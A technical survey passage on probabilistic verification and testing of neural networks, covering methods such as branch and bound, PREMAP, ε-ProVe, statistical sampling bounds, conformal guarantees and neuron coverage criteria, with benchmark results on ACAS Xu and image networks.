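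The running time of exact counting rises steeply with the number of inputs. It took 196 to 234 minutes on small networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs, but had not finished after 24 hours with five or ten inputs. It also ran out of time on the ACAS Xu networks. Marzari and colleagues therefore added a randomised version, which gives bounds that hold with a stated confidence instead of certainty. A later exact counter, ProVe_SLR, processes many boxes in parallel and took 4.5 to 12.5 hours on each of three ACAS Xu networks.

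### Probabilistic branch and bound

A user who only needs to know that the rate is below 3% can stop long before the count is complete. Boetius and colleagues designed a form of branch and bound that allows this. It starts with lower and upper limits of 0 and 1 on the probability that the property holds. In each round, it applies CROWN's linear bounds to the undecided boxes with the highest probability. It adds the probability of each verified box to the lower limit, and subtracts the probability of each box where the property fails throughout from the upper limit. It then splits the boxes that remain undecided.

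The table shows the resulting limits on the violation rate for φ2, with all inputs in the region equally likely. The last two columns give ProVe_SLR's results.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
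| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

After ten seconds the three ranges overlap, so it is unclear which network violates φ2 least. After an hour they no longer overlap, so the networks' order is certain even without the exact violation rates. Boetius and colleagues used a desktop computer without a graphics processor, while ProVe_SLR's times come from more powerful hardware.

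They also prove that the limits converge on the true probability if the verifier's bounds tighten as boxes shrink, the selection rule eventually selects every box, and the output has zero probability of lying exactly on the threshold. The one-input function shows why the last condition is needed. It equals exactly 0.6 from x = 0.5 onwards. If the property were f(x) ≥ 0.6, interval arithmetic would always produce bounds slightly below and slightly above 0.6 there, and half of the region would never be decided.

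The method requires an input distribution for which the probability of a box is easy to calculate. Suitable distributions include those of independent variables that each follow a standard distribution, and Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on each other. For correlated Gaussian inputs, Boetius and colleagues start with independent inputs and add a linear layer in front of the network to correlate them.

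Limits on several probabilities can also be combined to check fairness. A common rule requires the share of favourable decisions in a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the share in an advantaged group. Dividing the lower limit for the first group by the upper limit for the second gives a guaranteed lower limit on this ratio. Boetius and colleagues tested this on networks that predict from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The algorithm finished in less than 30 minutes with up to seven input variables, but did not finish within an hour with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values.

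### PREMAP: polytopes inside and around the preimage

Boxes fit poorly when the boundary between satisfying and failing inputs runs diagonally, and splitting along every input dimension is infeasible for images. PREMAP, a method developed mainly at the University of Oxford, instead uses polytopes to approximate the preimage of an output condition. The preimage is the set of all inputs in the region whose outputs meet the condition. An inner approximation contains only inputs from the preimage, and an outer approximation contains the whole preimage.

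*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) derives these sets from linear bounds. In the one-input example, a linear bound proves the property for every x above 0.4. Clip-and-Verify could discard that range, while PREMAP keeps it as its inner approximation. The outer approximation is every x above 0.2, because f(x) is at most x + 0.1 and so can exceed 0.3 only there. The violation rate must therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.4, even without any cuts.

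Splitting on whether ReLU(x − 0.5) is active makes f linear in each part, so both approximations run from 0.2 to 1 and the rate is exactly 0.2.

For a larger network, PREMAP builds an inner approximation as follows:

1. It computes a first polytope for the whole region, with one inequality for each condition on the output. Zhang and colleagues use a network that assigns a position to one of four parking lots. To find positions that certainly belong to the first lot, they need three inequalities, each of which ensures that the first lot's score is at least as high as another lot's.
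2. It selects the part of the region where the polytope misses the largest estimated volume of the preimage.
3. It splits this part in two, either on an input or on the state of a ReLU.
4. It computes a new polytope for each half and adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to make the polytope as large as possible. An ordinary verifier would adjust them to raise the lowest output in the region.
5. It repeats the last three steps until the polytopes fill a chosen share of the preimage or time runs out.

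The polytopes do not overlap, so their total volume gives a lower limit on the share of inputs that satisfy the property, even if the run is unfinished. An outer approximation may include failing inputs, so it cannot provide this limit, but it does provide a lower limit on the violation rate.

Calculating a polytope's exact volume takes a lot of computation, so PREMAP estimates volumes from random points. Every input in an inner polytope certainly satisfies the property, but the share of the region that the polytopes fill is only an estimate.

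### Results on images

The first version of PREMAP could handle some MNIST problems. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a correction like β-CROWN's for the assumptions that define each branch, and reports average gains in precision of up to 58.6% on an MNIST task. Convolutional networks, the usual type for photographs, were still too difficult because they have so many ReLUs. In one network for images of 32 by 32 pixels, the first layer alone has 28,800 ReLUs.

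*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduced PREMAP2 for such networks. The original method gave priority to splitting ReLUs that divided the sample points evenly. PREMAP2 estimates how much error each ReLU's linear bounds cause and splits those with large errors. It also draws new points when a part has too few, and skips detailed calculations for parts that the points show to be empty or already complete.

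They tested it on photographs of traffic signs in which every pixel of a rectangular patch, 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels in size, could take any colour. The patch represents a sticker or graffiti. Each image has 3,072 inputs, but only 27 to 108 of them vary. The table shows how often each tool found inner polytopes that fill at least 90% of the estimated preimage within ten minutes. ProbSpec, Boetius and colleagues' tool, splits only on inputs. In the hard cases, at least one tool had to split the region.

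| Network and cases | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, all | 50% | 85% | 29% |
| Fully connected, hard | 32% | 79% | 4% |
| Convolutional, all | 36% | 70% | 13% |
| Convolutional, hard | 30% | 68% | 5% |

The volumes also show which parts of an image affect its classification. Björklund and colleagues moved a 4-by-4 patch across a speed-limit sign and estimated the share of all possible patches at each position that leave the classification unchanged. The share was slightly lower near the digit 5, which distinguishes the sign from those for other speed limits. A standard verifier would report only whether some patch at each position can change the classification.

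PREMAP2 can weight its sample points to represent a non-uniform distribution, but the estimates become unreliable when a few points carry most of the weight. In a fairness test with five input variables, it found that a network predicted a high income for 51.1% to 53.2% of women and 66.9% to 68.5% of men, averaged over several runs. Björklund and colleagues conclude that the gap always exceeds the permitted 0.15. These averages do not support this, because they allow a gap as small as 0.137.

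Neuron splitting also works with the probability limits used in branch and bound, although Boetius and colleagues had considered this difficult because splitting produces irregular shapes. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) replace each part with two simpler sets defined by linear bounds, one inside it and one containing it. If the inputs are Gaussian, so are the weighted sums in these bounds, which makes the calculation manageable. Other distributions may require random sampling, which adds sampling error to the limits. To choose the next split, the method can estimate for each ReLU the probability that an input falls where the linear bounds leave the ReLU's state unclear. Wang and Tsiotras prove the method sound and complete for ReLU networks, and report that it did better than earlier methods on problems with medium- to high-dimensional inputs, including MNIST and CIFAR-10.

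### The probabilistic hull method

With few inputs, boxes remain attractive because their probabilities are easy to calculate. The difficulty is to place the cuts so that large boxes lie entirely on one side of the safety boundary, where the property changes from holding to failing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use sample points to decide where to cut. A "probabilistic hull" is a box aligned with a Gaussian input distribution. The method works as follows:

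1. It selects the undecided box with the highest probability. The first box is large enough to contain almost all of the distribution, for example 99.999%.
2. It runs the network on sample points in the box. If some satisfy the property and others fail, it discards points at random, with a higher chance for those whose outputs are far from the safety boundary, and draws replacements. Most of the remaining points lie near the boundary.
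3. It fits a regression tree to the points. Such a tree predicts a number through a series of questions like "is the distance below 0.3?", and each question cuts the box in two. The algorithm chooses questions that make the outputs on each side as similar as possible, with a preference for inputs along which the points are widely spread.
4. CROWN checks every box at the end of the tree and classifies it as safe, unsafe or undecided. The undecided boxes return to the queue.

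The samples affect only where the cuts are placed. CROWN has to prove every classification, so the bounds on the probability are certain even if the samples miss part of the boundary. RF-ProVe, from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026), also builds regions with decision trees but checks them by further sampling, so its guarantees are statistical.

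Li and colleagues prove that the total undecided probability eventually falls below any chosen value. To save time in their experiments, they used a weaker rule and stopped once no undecided box had a probability above a cutoff. Thousands of boxes just below the cutoff can still add up to a large total probability.

### Results on ACAS Xu

The main competitor was ProbStar, a tool from 2023 that follows the set of possible inputs through the network. Whenever a ReLU could be active or inactive, ProbStar splits the set into branches so that the network is linear on each one. It can then compute the probability of the safe part of each branch. To limit the number of branches, it drops those below a cutoff probability, and their inputs remain undecided.

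The table shows five of the nine ACAS Xu networks tested, with a cutoff of 10⁻⁵ for both methods and parallel computing switched off.

| Network | Undecided, hull method | Undecided, ProbStar | Time, hull method | Time, ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 1.5% | 6.3% | 124 s | 2,840 s |
| 2-2 | 6.8% | 8.8% | 1,249 s | 3,870 s |
| 2-9 | 4.6% | 12.0% | 819 s | 6,716 s |
| 3-7 | 7.6% | 8.6% | 1,818 s | 4,187 s |
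| 5-3 | 2.7% | 4.6% | 337 s | 1,307 s |

The hull method left less of the region undecided on all nine networks and was between 2.3 and 23 times faster. The factor of 23 comes from network 1-6. Li and colleagues had also tuned the method on that network by trying 250 combinations of settings, so the other networks are a fairer test of the method.

ProbStar was better at proving violations. On eight of the nine networks, its upper limit on the safe probability was lower than the hull method's. For network 1-6, ProbStar proved a violation rate of at least 0.28%, while the hull method's lower limit on that rate was zero to six decimal places. Since both methods give guaranteed limits, a user could run both and keep the tighter lower and upper limits. For network 2-2, this would put the safe probability between 92.4% and 98.0% and reduce the undecided share to 5.6%.

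Plain branch and bound exceeded the two-hour time limit on all nine networks. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the version tested always halves the longest side of a box, while Boetius and colleagues got their best results with a rule that estimates which cut will tighten the bounds most. Boetius and colleagues' method also gives valid bounds whenever it stops, but Li and colleagues don't report these bounds for the runs that timed out.

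A second comparison does include these limits. It uses versions of the ACAS Xu networks with a smooth activation function, tanh, which ProbStar cannot handle. After at most 30 minutes, the hull method left between 1.4% and 7.8% undecided, and branch and bound left between 1.6% and 23.2%.

The violation rates in the two studies are not comparable because Boetius and colleagues use a uniform distribution, while Li and colleagues use a Gaussian one. Li and colleagues also describe the property differently. In their version, "clear of conflict" must never get the lowest score, because the advisory with the lowest score is the one recommended.

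### Why much of the rocket lander stays undecided

The other test used networks that control a simulated rocket landing on a platform at sea. Each network has 100 ReLUs and nine inputs, which describe the rocket's position, velocity, tilt and previous control actions. The two properties require the network to take corrective action when the rocket is tilted between 6 and 20 degrees to one side and is not already recovering. Li and colleagues raised the cutoff to 10⁻³ for both methods. They expected branch and bound to need too many boxes, so they did not run it.

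| Network and property | Undecided, hull method | Undecided, ProbStar | Time, hull method | Time, ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 0, property 1 | 65.1% | 71.5% | 172 s | 418 s |
| Network 0, property 2 | 26.3% | 83.2% | 85 s | 598 s |
| Network 1, property 1 | 23.0% | 55.4% | 71 s | 438 s |
| Network 1, property 2 | 7.9% | 35.7% | 23 s | 320 s |

In the first row, the hull method settled only about a third of the probability. It stopped after less than three minutes because every undecided box had fallen below the cutoff. Those boxes held 65% of the probability, so there must have been at least 650 of them.

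If each cut halves a box's probability, a box falls below 10⁻³ after ten cuts, about one for each of the lander's nine inputs. The boxes are still very wide at that point, and CROWN's bounds are loose on wide boxes. The ACAS Xu cutoff allows 17 cuts, more than three for each of the five inputs. A lower cutoff would therefore reduce the undecided share for the lander but make the run longer.

The number of boxes needed to reduce the undecided share grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose the undecided boxes form a thin layer along the safety boundary. Making them half as wide in every direction roughly halves the thickness of the layer, and with it the undecided share. With one input, the boundary is a point, which one smaller box can cover. With five inputs, covering the boundary takes 2⁴ = 16 times as many boxes as before, and with nine inputs it takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many. Careful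 cuts reduce the number of boxes wasted far from the boundary but do not change this growth.

Li and colleagues also found that some boxes needed many cuts even though the boundary barely touched them. They suggest shrinking such a box until it no longer touches the boundary, so that most of it can be classified at once. They also propose regions with curved sides, which could follow the boundary more closely than boxes.

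## What sampling inside a region can guarantee

The more inputs a network has, the harder it is to prove how large its violation rate is. Random testing avoids this difficulty because the number of tests needed to put an upper bound on the violation rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network. However, some violations may remain, and the bound may occasionally be wrong.

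### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from a region, and the network satisfies the property on all of them. Let p be the share of the region on which the property holds. Each test passes with probability p, so all n pass with probability pⁿ. If p is below some value R, that probability is less than Rⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can therefore claim that p is at least R, with confidence

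a = 1 − Rⁿ

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(1 − a) / ln R. With R = 0.995 and a = 0.999, the formula gives 1,378.1, so the tester needs 1,379 tests. The same number is enough for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and for an image classifier with thousands.

The 99.9% confidence describes the procedure. If more than 0.5% of a region violates the property, all 1,379 tests will pass less than once in a thousand attempts. At this confidence, the number of tests needed is roughly 6.9 divided by the highest violation rate the tester will tolerate. A maximum rate of one in a million requires about 6.9 million tests, and one in a billion requires 6.9 billion.

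The limit applies to the distribution the tester samples from. If some inputs are up to ten times as likely in use as in the test, a limit of 0.5% guarantees only a violation rate below 5% in use.

In 1942, the statistician Samuel Wilks published a related result for measured values, known as tolerance limits. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of future values will be no smaller than the smallest of n sampled values. The same confidence applies to the claim that at least a share R will be no larger than the largest sampled value. Claiming both limits at once takes more samples for the same confidence, because either could be wrong. With R = 0.995, 1,379 samples give only 99.2% confidence in the whole range, and 99.9% confidence takes 1,843.

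### Testing many regions

A tester who checks 10,000 regions, each with 99.9% confidence, may wrongly accept about ten of them. For m independent claims to hold together with confidence a, each needs confidence a^(1/m), so

n ≥ ln(1 − a^(1/m)) / ln R

For 10,000 regions, this gives 3,216 tests per region, only 2.3 times as many as for a single region.

The number m has to include the regions that fail the test. Suppose a tester examines 10,000 regions, each with a violation rate of 0.6%, and runs 1,379 tests on each. Almost all the regions fail, but on average two or three pass by luck. If the tester reports only those, every reported region exceeds the promised limit of 0.5%.

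### ε-ProVe

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses Wilks' result to list the parts of a region where a property appears to hold. The exact version of this task, which the paper calls AllDNN-Verification, is to find the set of all inputs in the region for which the network satisfies the property. A complete list would also give the number of violations, so the task is at least as hard as counting them exactly.

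Their approximate method, ε-ProVe, resembles branch and bound with tests in place of proofs:

1. It adds an output unit to the network whose value is negative exactly when the property fails.
2. It takes an undecided box, runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from it, and records the smallest and largest outputs.
3. If the smallest output is at least zero, the box goes on the safe list. If the largest is negative, the box goes on the unsafe list.
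4. If the samples disagree, ε-ProVe cuts the box in two where the cut best separates passing samples from failing ones. Both parts return to the queue.
5. It stops when no boxes are left or the remaining ones have reached a minimum width ε. Boxes that are still undecided stay off the safe list.

The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the safe share, computed by exact counting for the first two networks and estimated from a million random samples for the others. The ACAS Xu property is φ2.

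| Network | Inputs | "Safe" boxes | Share listed as safe | Time | Exact or sampled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network 20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% |
| Small test network 56 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46% |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% |
| ACAS Xu N₂,₁ | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% |
| ACAS Xu N₄,₉ | 5 | 601 | 99.62% | 4.3 s | 99.85% |

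Exact counting took more than three hours on each of the small networks. Where ε-ProVe cuts also makes a large difference. When it chose at random which input to cut, it produced 22,853 boxes for N₂,₁ in 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

Anyone who only wants the violation rate is better off with plain sampling. A million samples took about half a second per ACAS Xu network. For the three networks whose exact rates Boetius and colleagues list, the sampled rates were within 0.06 percentage points of the exact ones. ε-ProVe has the advantage of showing where the safe and unsafe inputs are. Developers can use the unsafe boxes for retraining, or build a run-time shield from the list of boxes.

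### What "safe" means in ε-ProVe

A verified region contains no violations, but a box on ε-ProVe's safe list may contain violations in up to 0.5% of its volume, and this limit holds only with a stated confidence. The difference matters most when violations are rare. The sampled violation rate of N₂,₁ is 0.75%, so the guarantee would still hold if the "safe" boxes contained about two thirds of all the violations. For N₄,₉, the rate is 0.15%, which is below the limit, so ε-ProVe could put the entire region on the safe list as a single box without breaking its guarantee.

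In practice, the boxes contained far fewer violations than the guarantee permits. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 "safe" boxes of a third small network and found violations in two of them, at rates of 0.031% and 0.0488%. They compare these rates with a permitted maximum of 0.05%, but R = 0.995 permits 0.5%. For one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe classified the whole region as safe after 0.4 seconds. The property does hold there, but proving it required a conventional verifier, VeriNet.

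The ε-ProVe theorem adjusts the sample size for the number of boxes on the final lists, but ε-ProVe could wrongly accept any box it examines. With at most 18 successive cuts, it can examine no more than 524,287 boxes. With 3,500 samples each, the chance of wrongly accepting even one is at most 1.3%, so the guaranteed confidence drops only slightly, from 99.9% to 98.7%.

### The coverage theorem

The theorem also promises that ε-ProVe finds a certain share of the safe area. Let the d inputs range from 0 to 1, and suppose the safe area can be divided into boxes at least kε wide in every dimension, with k at least 3. Then, with the stated confidence, the safe list covers at least

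((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

of the safe area. The factor comes from the grid, with steps of ε, on which the cuts lie. A safe box that does not line up with the grid can lose up to one step at each end, which leaves k − 2 of its k steps in each dimension. The guaranteed share falls quickly as the number of inputs grows.

| k | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 22 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.000000003% |
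| 10 | 64% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 96% | 90% | 64% |

A further condition, R > 1 − εᵈ, weakens the guarantee further. When every sample in a box fails, the whole box goes on the unsafe list, including any small safe area the samples missed. The condition prevents this by requiring even the smallest grid cell, with volume εᵈ, to fill more than 1 − R of the region.

With R = 0.995 and five inputs, ε⁵ must exceed 0.005, so ε must exceed 0.346. The safe boxes must then be at least 3 × 0.346 = 1.04 wide, but the region is only 1 wide, so the theorem guarantees no coverage for ACAS Xu.

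A stricter R would help only with a very large number of samples. With ε = 0.1, R has to exceed 0.99999, which takes about 691,000 samples per box. k could then be at most 10, so the guaranteed share would still be no more than 33%.

The limit on violations inside the "safe" boxes does not depend on this condition, so it remains valid. Coverage was also high in the experiments, though this is not guaranteed. For N₂,₁, the volume of the safe list is about 98% of the estimated safe volume.

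### Fewer boxes, and sampling inside a verifier

Thousands of small boxes are hard to interpret. RF-ProVe, the successor to ε-ProVe, trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 sampled inputs and collects the boxes in which every sample satisfies the property. It then draws fresh samples from each box and discards the box if any of them fails. On two control tasks, this second check reduced the share of the returned volume that violated the property from 3.4%–3.5% to 0.3%.

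The hardest task was to steer an aircraft into formation with another. The goal was to cover 90% of the inputs that lead to a particular action.

| Method | Regions | Coverage | Violations inside | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Only PREMAP proves that its regions are correct, whereas RF-ProVe gives a statistical guarantee. On a simpler collision-avoidance benchmark, both covered about 90% with 15 regions, PREMAP in 12.8 seconds and RF-ProVe in 0.3 seconds. RF-ProVe's speed is little reason to accept a statistical guarantee when a proof takes only 13 seconds.

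RF-ProVe has two theoretical weaknesses. First, it skips the fresh samples when a box already contains enough training samples. The stated confidence does not strictly apply to such boxes, because the zero-failure bound requires samples drawn after the box is chosen, and the tree chose these boxes because their training samples all passed. Second, RF-ProVe's coverage theorem keeps the factor from ε-ProVe and needs far more training data than Marzari and colleagues used. With their settings, it requires more than 1.4 million samples for two inputs and 1.4 billion for four.

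*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling inside the verifier's calculations. CROWN's linear bounds depend on guaranteed limits on the values that enter each ReLU, and these limits are often much too wide. The method replaces them with the smallest and largest values in a random sample, which gives tighter bounds on the output.

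Wilks' result limits how often a value falls outside such a range, but not how far outside. Marzari and colleagues therefore use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small values, to limit the distance too. On MNIST and CIFAR networks, they report robust radii up to 3.62 times those from conventional verifiers, with at least 99% confidence. The larger radii come with a weaker guarantee, so they do not mean the conventional verifiers did worse.

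Their first lemma also contains a mistake. It gives the confidence for a whole range as 1 − Rⁿ, which is correct for the smallest or the largest value alone but too high for both together.

### Estimating very rare failures

If the violation rate is one in a billion, even millions of plain samples will probably all pass. Multilevel splitting, a technique from the 1950s, estimates such rates by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to violating the property and reaches zero when the property fails:

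1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that the best-scoring 10% reach, and discard the others.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy through many small random steps, and reject any step that would take it below the level. This spreads the copies out over the inputs that reach the level.
5. Repeat from the second step until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

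The one-input function f from the section on splitting shows why this works. Let x range from 0 to 1, and let the property be f(x) > 0.1001, which fails only for x up to 0.0001. A plain test with 1,379 samples would miss this failure 87% of the time. With splitting, the first three rounds keep samples below about 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in turn. In the fourth round, about a tenth of the inputs violate the property. The estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, and each factor is easy to measure.

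If the property always holds, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero.

Splitting was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the network's 500 properties, 172 have counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property found none for eight of them. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. For each of those eight properties, the zero-failure bound still limits the violation rate to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 99.9% confidence, which is useful even though the property does not hold.

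The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. Another experiment tracked an MNIST network as it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. After about 20 passes through the data, the network began to get worse at resisting changes of up to 0.3, which a verdict of "violated" alone would not have shown.

An estimate of zero does not prove that the region has no failures, and neither does a falsifier's failed search. The method works only if the score rises towards the failures and the small steps can reach them. If the failures lie in an isolated pocket, the samples may gather around a harmless peak elsewhere. The zero-failure bound avoids this problem because it holds for a failing area of any shape.

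### Conformal guarantees

The zero-failure bound only works if every sample passes. Conformal methods can set a limit that a few samples exceed, and they work with any numerical score, such as the distance between a network's output and a reference output. The tester calculates the scores of m random inputs, sorts them, and uses the ℓ-th smallest as the limit. The confidence that at least a share R of all inputs stays within this limit is

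1 − B(R; ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ)

where B is the cumulative beta distribution, a standard function in statistical software. If the tester chooses the largest score, so that ℓ = m, this becomes 1 − Rᵐ, the zero-failure bound again. With 8,000 samples and R = 0.999, the largest score gives 99.97% confidence and the second largest gives 99.7%.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies this to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. One of its networks outputs more than 8 million numbers for a single street scene. Combining separate guarantees for each pixel would give a very weak guarantee for the whole image. A conformal method avoids this by giving the entire output for each sampled image a single score.

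A simple limit on that score would allow each output to vary independently, which is usually far too cautious. Instead, the method collects the outputs of up to 4,000 altered images and takes their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. It then measures how far the outputs of further samples lie outside the hull, and enlarges the hull by the conformal limit. If one class has the highest score for a pixel throughout the enlarged set, the pixel's class is settled. With 8,000 samples, this guarantees 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence, and took 5.6 to 18.3 minutes on average for three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters.

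Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier NNV's 2025 competition entry included a conformal method for larger networks, which NNV's developers say provides only probabilistic guarantees. The scoring rules had no separate category for such answers, so a statistical "verified" earned as many points as a proof unless someone produced a counterexample.

### Random inputs and an adversary's choice

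Hashemi and colleagues describe their altered images as adversarial and call a pixel robust if its class stays the same under every permitted change. Their guarantee is weaker than this definition because they draw the changes at random. It covers at least 99.9% of random changes, but an attacker would search specifically for a change that the guarantee doesn't cover.

When there are many inputs, random changes also represent attacks poorly. Suppose an attacker can darken each of 100 pixels by any amount from 0% to 100%. If the amounts are independent and uniformly random, their average is almost always close to 50%. The chance that all 100 pixels are at least 90% darkened is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so no realistic sample would include such an image, although an attacker could choose it.

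Failures can be close to every input even when the violation rate is small. For example, a network might take 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 and fail whenever all of them are below 0.99. The failing box fills 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the space, or about 0.04%, so the network easily meets a limit of 0.5%. Yet an attacker can reach a failure from any input by changing each pixel by little more than 0.01.

The appropriate guarantee depends on where the inputs come from. For sensor noise or other chance disturbances, the violation rate is the relevant measure, provided the tester samples from a realistic distribution and sets a strict enough limit on the rate. A system that receives one random input per second from a region with a 0.5% violation rate fails about once every 200 seconds. If there is an effective attacker, Webb and colleagues suggest that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter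 more than how common counterexamples are. They also warn that their method may miss counterexamples that are too rare or have no volume.

Sampling can provide a guarantee against an attacker if the developers change the classifier. Randomized smoothing, one of the methods to which Marzari and colleagues compare theirs, adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that most copies receive. A small change to the image hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote cannot shift abruptly. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class receives a share p of more than half, that class keeps its majority for every change with a Euclidean length below

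σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. Sampling is necessary only to establish a lower limit on p, and once that limit is correct, the guarantee includes the worst change an attacker could choose within the radius. It applies to the smoothed classifier, though. The original network may still fail at the same distance, and each classification now takes many runs of the network instead of one.

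## Measuring what a test set has covered

The statistical limits in the previous section apply only to inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Many test sets were instead collected by hand or produced by a program searching for failures. For these sets, testers often report coverage. They divide the network's internal states or its possible inputs into cells and measure the share of cells that at least one test has reached. Programs that generate tests can then target the unreached cells.

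Developers of ordinary software have long used statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. This measure is almost useless for a neural network because the network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the systems tested, but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

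### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of statements. If T is the test set, N the set of neurons and t a threshold, neuron coverage is

|{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

or the share of neurons whose output exceeds the threshold for at least one test. The figure depends heavily on t. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons in which the same outputs count as 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

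The DeepXplore program tests several networks that do the same task. It starts from an image on which they agree and follows their gradients towards inputs that activate unused neurons and make one network disagree with the rest. The disagreement is the test oracle, so nobody has to label the new images, but the program misses mistakes that all the networks share. In one case, a slightly darker image made a driving network turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left. DeepXplore took about a second on a laptop to find each input, and its tests reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

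Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built a similar tool called DeepTest for driving networks, state the assumption behind this approach, which is that a network behaves similarly on inputs with similar neuron coverage. They treat such inputs as one equivalence class, so one test per class would be enough if the assumption were true. Taken literally, the assumption is too loose, because two inputs can activate the same number of neurons but none of the same ones. It also fails for inputs that activate exactly the same neurons. In the one-input example from the section on splitting, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, only the first ReLU is active between 0 and 0.5. If the property is f(x) > 0.3, a test at 0.4 passes and a test at 0.1 fails.

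Tian and colleagues offer some evidence that coverage is related to behaviour, since changes in neuron coverage correlated with changes in the steering angle. They altered road images in nine ways, including rain, fog and blur, and checked whether the steering stayed roughly the same. Combining these alterations doubled neuron coverage on average compared with the original test images, and their tool, DeepTest, found thousands of errors in three networks from a public driving competition.

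### Finer divisions of a network's states

A single test at x = 0.6 activates both ReLUs in the one-input example, which brings neuron coverage to 100% without testing the range up to 0.2, where the property fails. Researchers have therefore proposed criteria with more cells. The table shows how many cells some of these criteria define for the 300 ReLUs of one ACAS Xu network.

| Criterion | What counts as a cell | Cells |
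|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | one active ReLU | 300 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | one ReLU's value above or below its range in training | 600 |
| Sign-sign coverage | a pair of ReLUs in neighbouring hidden layers | 12,500 |
| Multisection coverage | one of 100 slices of a ReLU's range in training | 30,000 |
| Full activation patterns | one combination of states for all ReLUs | up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

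Some of these cells may be impossible to reach. For example, if a ReLU was inactive for at least one training input, its recorded minimum output is zero, and its output cannot fall below that. A tester who stops at 80% coverage may therefore have missed anywhere from none to a fifth of the reachable cells.

Sun, Huang and colleagues introduced sign-sign coverage in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), adapting it from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which avionics developers use for their most critical software. In a program, a decision is a true-or-false expression, and its conditions are its parts. MC/DC requires tests that show each condition can change the decision on its own. Four tests are enough for the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4".

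| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. The decision also differs within each pair.

Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two tests cover a pair of neurons if the earlier neuron changes state between the tests, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron changes state. Three other criteria replace one or both of these state changes with a large change in value.

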